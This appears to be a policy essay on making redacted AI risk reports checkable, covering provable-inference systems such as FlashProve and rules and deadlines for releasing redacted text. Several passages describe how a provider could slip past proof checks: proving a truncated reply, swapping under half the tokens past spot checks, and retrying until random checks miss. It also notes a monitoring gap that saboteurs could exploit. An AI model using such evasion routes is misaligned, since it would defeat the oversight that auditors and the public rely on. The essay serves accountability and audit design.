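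Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. A provider commits to a model and can then prove that a reply came from it without revealing the weights. Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives performance figures. Committing to the model takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. One H100 then proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary computer with 24 processor threads can check it in about 17 seconds. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

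Before FlashProve, only one proof had been made of Maverick's replies, and it took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster, although the hardware may have differed.

An overhead of 72 times is too much for all of a company's traffic but practical for a safety test. For a model of Maverick's size, one H100 would take about half an hour to prove the answers to 200 multiple-choice questions of about 1,000 tokens each. Outside evaluators such as METR could use the same commitment to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get, which they currently have to take on trust.

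### What FlashProve's proofs cover

Solberg's *Sable* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the most likely next one after the text so far. One token is enough for the letter of a multiple-choice answer but not for a laboratory protocol. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. Models often choose at random among several likely tokens, and FlashProve does not check those choices. A reply that has been cut short still passes as complete, so a developer could remove a dangerous paragraph from the end and prove the rest.

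Song, an independent researcher with another competing system, objects in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) that FlashProve does not prove the model companies actually run. Their systems calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and the workload. FlashProve uses a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. Solberg reports that this version's most likely next token differed from the standard 16-bit version's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. These differences may hardly affect the average score on a multiple-choice test, but in a sabotage test where the model acts for thousands of steps, one different token can lead to different behaviour. A developer could avoid the mismatch by serving the whole-number version to its customers, if they accepted the loss of accuracy.

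The two rival systems make different compromises:

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation proved | Whole-number version of the model | Whole-number version of the model | The model as companies normally run it |
| Coverage | One token by default | Every token, including random choices and the stopping point | A random sample of the calculation |
| Largest model in the main tests | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion | 30 billion for one component; 4 billion for a fuller trial |
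| Cost | 72 to 94 times normal running | 41 to 50 times | 450 seconds for one proof with a 0.6-billion-parameter model |
| Are the weights hidden? | Yes | No | That is the aim, but the proof for the fastest version is unfinished |

The overhead ratios are not strictly comparable because Anthropic and Solberg measured normal running on different systems. Sable's coverage would suit a safety test best, but about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. Solberg recommends Sable for auditors of models whose weights are already public, which excludes most models in frontier risk reports.

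Song's spot checks follow the same arithmetic as an inspector's random sample of redactions. They are meant to catch a provider that gets at least half of the calculation wrong. Song makes 105 checks in each of three groups, so the chance of missing such a fault in one group is about 2.5 × 10^−32. The chance has to be this small because a provider could secretly retry quintillions of times until the random checks missed its mistakes. But a provider that replaced slightly less than half of the tokens in every reply could still pass. That may be tolerable for a customer who suspects that a cheaper model is answering, but it would make the checks useless for a weapons test, where the dangerous part of an answer might be one sentence. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth, with the same chance of missing a fault, would take about 6.6 times as many checks per proof.

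The software needs checking too. Claude helped build FlashProve, and Anthropic acknowledged that Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team proved the main security guarantees in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. Somebody outside the company should compare the three before relying on FlashProve to verify Anthropic's claims about its own models.

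### Redactions that no calculation can check

Most of the redacted material in a risk report does not come from running a model. On the invented page, only the virology score does, and a human contractor graded the answers. FlashProve could help prove what the model wrote, but not that the contractor graded it fairly. The developer can offer little more than a commitment for the contractor's name and the gap in monitoring. It could also commit to the computing ratio and prove that it falls within a range, but readers would still depend on the developer's own measurement.

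None of these methods would have revealed the fault in Anthropic's biological weapons filters if the company had applied them only to its report. A commitment to the February 2026 text would have preserved a mistaken account. Proofs about the filters themselves might have worked better. Such filters are often AI models too, so a company could in principle require proof that the filter had run on each exchange, and a missing proof would have exposed the fault on the first day. But the contractors' platforms generated about 133 million exchanges, more than eight times what one FlashProve commitment covers. An ordinary alarm that sounded whenever the filter was off would also have cost far less.

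## Releasing redacted material after a delay

A good reason for a redaction can expire. Once a company repairs a gap in its monitoring, a description of the gap is much less useful to a saboteur, and a training method that was secret in 2026 may be common knowledge by 2028. But neither California nor New York requires a developer to restore the text once the reason for removing it has expired. For decades, the federal government has had rules that set firm dates for releasing its own old secrets, but agencies often miss those dates by years.

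### When classified records come out

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the current rules for classified information. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) still issues guidance under the order. In August 2026, for example, it updated its list of the agencies that may keep some information secret for more than 25 years (ISOO, 2026).

When officials classify information, they must choose a date or event, such as the end of a military operation, when the secrecy will end. They base this choice on how long the information is likely to stay sensitive. If they cannot settle on an earlier date, the information stays classified for ten years, or for up to 25 if its sensitivity requires it. These limits do not apply to the identities of human sources or to key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Officials must also mark the document with the date or event and a concise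 reason for classifying it. SB 53 requires developers to give a reason for a redaction but not an end date.

Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically on 31 December of the year they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them. An agency can exempt specific information on nine grounds, for example because it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or reveal a current weakness in a security system. The agency must give at least a year's notice, explain why the information should stay secret, and name a new date or "a specific and independently verifiable event" for its release. Most exempted records are released by the 50th year and nearly all the rest by the 75th.

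A historian who doesn't want to wait can ask an agency to review a particular document. The agency must declassify whatever no longer meets the standard for secrecy, but it can decline the request if it reviewed the same information within the past two years. If the agency refuses, the historian can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, and the offices of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor. The CIA can add a temporary member when the panel considers CIA information. Only the president can overturn the panel's decisions, according to ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

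### The panel's record

The panel often disagrees with agencies. From 1996 through fiscal year 2015, it reviewed more than 2,400 documents and released additional text from more than 1,800 of them, according to *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted. One of these was a 1964 memo to President Lyndon Johnson about the emergency use of nuclear weapons. Defense agencies had withheld its substance, but the panel released the full memo in 1998.

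The panel released at least part of 77 percent of the documents it decided in fiscal year 2018 but 53 percent in 2019, according to its own figures (ISCAP, 2019). In 2024 the share was 79 percent, or 26 of 33 documents, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

Like the success rates of FOIA appeals, these figures are not error rates for all withheld documents. LLRX's *Unlocking History* reports that a core group of researchers filed most of the pending appeals, and they presumably know which documents are worth appealing. A secret may also become harmless while an appeal is pending. Still, the panel's members work for the government, and several come from agencies that classify a great deal. If even they usually find something to release, agencies are probably too slow to notice when their own secrets no longer need protection.

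The panel is also slow. Its backlog grew from 221 appeals in fiscal year 2010 to 1,286 in 2019, while the number it decided each year fell from 49 to 24. In 2024 it decided only 14 and had about 1,200 pending. At that rate it would need about 86 years to rule on them all, though it also closed 44 appeals that year because they were invalid or had been withdrawn.

More than half of the appeals pending before the panel were filed because an agency missed a deadline. An agency has one year to answer a request and 180 days to decide an internal appeal. If it does neither, the requester can go to the panel, but the case may wait there for a decade, so an agency can keep material secret for years by not responding.

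In August 2026 ISOO (2026) issued procedures that let the panel send such cases back to the agencies. An agency that ignored the one-year deadline then gets another year, which does little to deter delay. A new requirement that agencies update their classification guides to reflect the panel's rulings looks more useful, because one decision can then settle similar cases. Unredacted complained in 2017 that agencies seemed to learn little from the panel because the order only told them to "consider" its decisions. It is too early to know whether the new procedures will work.

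The executive order handles missed deadlines better when old records contain several agencies' secrets, as they often do. The National Declassification Center refers these records to each agency concerned. If an agency does not decide within a year of the referral, its information in those records is declassified automatically. The agency has to act to keep the secret, so a requester does not have to spend years trying to get it released.

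### The work behind automatic release

In practice, agencies review old records page by page before the automatic declassification deadline to find information they want to exempt. In fiscal year 2016, they reviewed 102.2 million pages and declassified 43.9 million, or 43 percent (Price 2017, *National Archives*). In 2024, the government had the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff working on declassification, including 390 on automatic declassification.

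There is no reliable figure for the current cost of declassification. ISOO warns that agencies' reported spending on the classification system changes too erratically from year to year to support firm conclusions. *Moving Beyond "A Declassification System That Does Not Work"*, by the Federation of American Scientists, quotes an older estimate from a National Archives official. The government acknowledged spending $1.343 billion on declassification from 1997 to 2007, excluding the intelligence agencies, whose spending was secret. Even so, the National Archives still held 408 million classified pages that were at least 25 years old. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president, blamed the backlog on the slow process of referring records between agencies.

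The release of famous records can be delayed too. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board complains that some records of the 9/11 Commission are still secret, against the commission's wishes. They include a 7,000-word summary of what intelligence agencies told the president about al-Qaeda before the attacks. When the National Security Archive asked the George W. Bush Library for records of a single meeting, it learned that a declassification review could not start for 12 years.

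AI may speed up the review of withheld material. By June 2024, the State Department had used it to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables. But AI developers have much less to review. METR found five redactions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, all made by Anthropic itself. The company could reconsider them in an afternoon, so the time needed for review wouldn't require a long delay.

### Shorter deadlines

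Security researchers who find flaws in software use much shorter deadlines. Under its *90+30 policy*, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, gives the software's maker 90 days to repair one. If the maker repairs it in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the repair, then publishes the details. Otherwise, it publishes when the 90 days end. The team can allow 14 more days if a repair is nearly ready. It cuts the deadline to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw, since silence then mainly protects the attackers.

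In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of announcing each flaw within about a week of reporting it. The announcement names the company and the product and gives the date when the 90 days will end, but includes no technical details (Willis, 2025). The trial also covers Big Sleep, a Google project that uses AI to find flaws. An AI developer could similarly print an expected release date beside each redaction.

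The deadline works because Project Zero holds the details and can publish them without the software maker's permission. METR is in a weaker position because Anthropic can require it to redact confidential findings. A developer that held the only copy of a passage could miss the deadline for releasing it as easily as federal agencies miss theirs.

American chemical companies also face a deadline, though a far longer one. Many of their confidentiality claims expire after ten years under the 2016 reform, and the first expired on 22 June 2026, according to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026). The agency began publishing a list of expiring claims in April. To extend a claim for another ten years, a company must justify it again and apply at least 30 days before it expires, as Bergeson & Campbell's *TSCA CBI Re-substantiation* explains. If the company misses that deadline,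 the agency may publish the information without further notice, according to the legal alert *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire*. Claims that never needed a justification do not expire, so companies have a reason to fit information into those categories.

### How long AI safety information stays sensitive

Some information about AI models may fall under the government's own classification rules. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a classified process for testing advanced models' cyber abilities (Mullick, 2026, *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks*). An official could keep the results secret for up to 25 years, which is a very long time in AI. OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared misuse. Two computer scientists from Brown University released their own version that August, and OpenAI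 released the original in November. Information classified for 25 years in 2019 would stay secret until 2044.

GPT-2 is only one case, and OpenAI withheld a model, not a passage from a risk report. Some kinds of safety information will lose their sensitivity much faster than others, so each kind needs its own date or event for release. There is little evidence on how long AI secrets remain valuable, and the periods suggested here are starting points.

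A description of an unrepaired weakness should stay hidden until the repair works. The developer may declare success too early, so an outside reviewer should repeat the original attack and confirm that it fails. The developer could publish the description 30 days after that, unless other companies use the same design and need more time. Project Zero's practice of publishing unrepaired flaws would be too dangerous here. Software users who learn of a flaw can stop using the program, but the public can't do anything about a gap in Anthropic's internal monitoring. An intruder who learns of the gap can exploit it. If the gap is still open after 90 days, the reviewer should instead announce that it is open, how serious it is, and when the developer now expects to close it.

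A training detail loses most of its commercial value when a rival publishes the equivalent. For example, Anthropic might eventually want to explain the "optimization pressure" that its training applied to Claude Opus 4's written reasoning. If another company had already published a similar method and its effects, Anthropic could not plausibly claim that the explanation would reveal much. A reviewer who had read the redacted passage could compare it with the published method. If Anthropic confirmed that it used the method, rivals would still learn that it works in a leading model, which might be useful to them.

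Rivals may keep the same method secret, each waiting for the other to publish first. Redacted training details therefore also need a release deadline, perhaps two years after the report. The developer could ask for an extension but would have to identify what a competitor could still learn from them.

A method for making a dangerous pathogen may never be safe to publish. The executive order similarly lets agencies keep the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction secret even after 50 years. The danger can also grow with time, because a technique that needs an expensive laboratory in 2026 might be possible with cheap equipment in 2036. Government biosecurity specialists should review the redaction every five years, and the text should stay hidden unless they decide to release it. This rule should cover only the method itself, not a model's score on a test that includes the method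 in one of its questions.

A fixed release date usually suits an account of an incident better. Under a six-month limit, Anthropic would publish an account in February 2027 of the incident it fully redacted in its August 2026 report. It could still remove a customer's name or the details of an unfixed weakness, and the reviewer would decide whether each removal was necessary.

| Information | When to release it | Who certifies | If nobody acts |
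|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired weakness | 30 days after the repair passes a test | Outside reviewer | After 90 days, the reviewer announces that it is still open |
| Training detail | When a rival publishes the equivalent, or after two years | Outside reviewer | Release after two years |
| Hazardous biological method | Perhaps never; review every five years | Government biosecurity specialists | The text stays hidden |
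| Incident account | Six months after the report | Nobody, unless the developer wants to remove something or delay | Release |

Each release event should be something an outsider can verify, as the executive order requires for exempted records. A condition such as "when the risk is acceptable" would let the developer postpone release indefinitely. If one passage contains several kinds of information, the developer should divide it. The executive order requires an official who combines several classified sources in a new document to give that document the longest secrecy period among them. If a developer followed the same rule, one sentence about a pathogen could keep a whole incident account secret forever.

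Two recent cases come fairly close to this kind of delayed release. Anthropic has promised to reveal the software flaws in its public ledger after they are fixed, and METR disclosed Anthropic's private estimate of its research acceleration. But the ledger concerns other people's software, and readers learned about the estimate because a reviewer disclosed it, not because a redaction had expired.

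### Objections

An old method that no longer gives OpenAI an advantage over Google might still save a weaker company a year of work, and that company may take less care with safety. This is a good objection to the two-year limit for training details, but it has less force when a rival has already published the equivalent, because the weaker company can read the rival's paper. When two years have passed and nothing similar is public, the reviewer could let the developer release only the part that matters to the safety argument. In the example above, the developer would disclose how strong the training pressure was and how it affected the model's written reasoning, but not the procedure for applying it.

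Delayed release also comes too late for anyone deciding whether to trust a model at its launch. By the time the public reads an incident account, the company may have replaced the model involved. The delay would be harmful if developers used it as an excuse to redact more at the start, arguing that readers would get everything eventually. So a release date cannot replace a good explanation or an outside review when the report comes out.

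But developers reuse arguments. If Anthropic's next report again argued that a model is safe partly because its predecessor was, readers could check that claim against newly released evidence about the predecessor. They could also check whether the company had labeled its redactions honestly. If a passage redacted for public safety turned out to be merely embarrassing, they would have reason to doubt the same label in the next report. Delayed release works better if the responsible executives still have their jobs. In fiscal year 2024 the appeals panel declassified records about American involvement in Laos in 1961. The records are valuable to historians, but releasing them more than 60 years later is unlikely to affect the officials who made the decisions.

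A promise to release private text might also make staff less candid, as the FBI argued about its drafts, and the later release won't include anything they left out. The risk is probably greater for opinions about colleagues than for facts that computers record automatically, so requiring a list of facts for each incident would help.

Companies can merge or fail before a release date arrives. When an agency closes without a successor, the government gives the power to declassify its records to whichever agency holds them, which must first consult others with an interest in the subject. A company that buys an AI developer could likewise inherit its release dates, but a bankrupt developer's creditors might prefer to sell its training secrets. A developer should therefore deposit the hidden text with an independent archive when it publishes a report, along with the release date for each passage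 and the random numbers that readers would need to verify the text. The archive should store hazardous biological methods separately, so that a bankruptcy could not lead to their publication by mistake.

The archive would be an attractive target for hackers. The developer could encrypt the deposit and divide the key between the archive and the outside reviewer, so that a thief would have to break into both. The archive and the reviewer would each need to back up their part of the key, since losing either part would make the text unreadable.

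Finally, California and New York require developers to keep the original text of a redacted passage for five years, but not to publish it afterward. A developer that redacted a passage in January 2027 could lawfully delete the original in January 2032 without ever releasing it. Similarly, classified records without permanent historical value may stay secret until an agency destroys them on schedule.

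Legislators could prevent this by requiring developers to release each passage or transfer it to the archive before deleting it. The retention period would also have to last at least until the release date, including any extension. If keeping a hazardous biological method had become more dangerous than losing the record, the archive might reasonably ask a court or regulator for permission to destroy the text.
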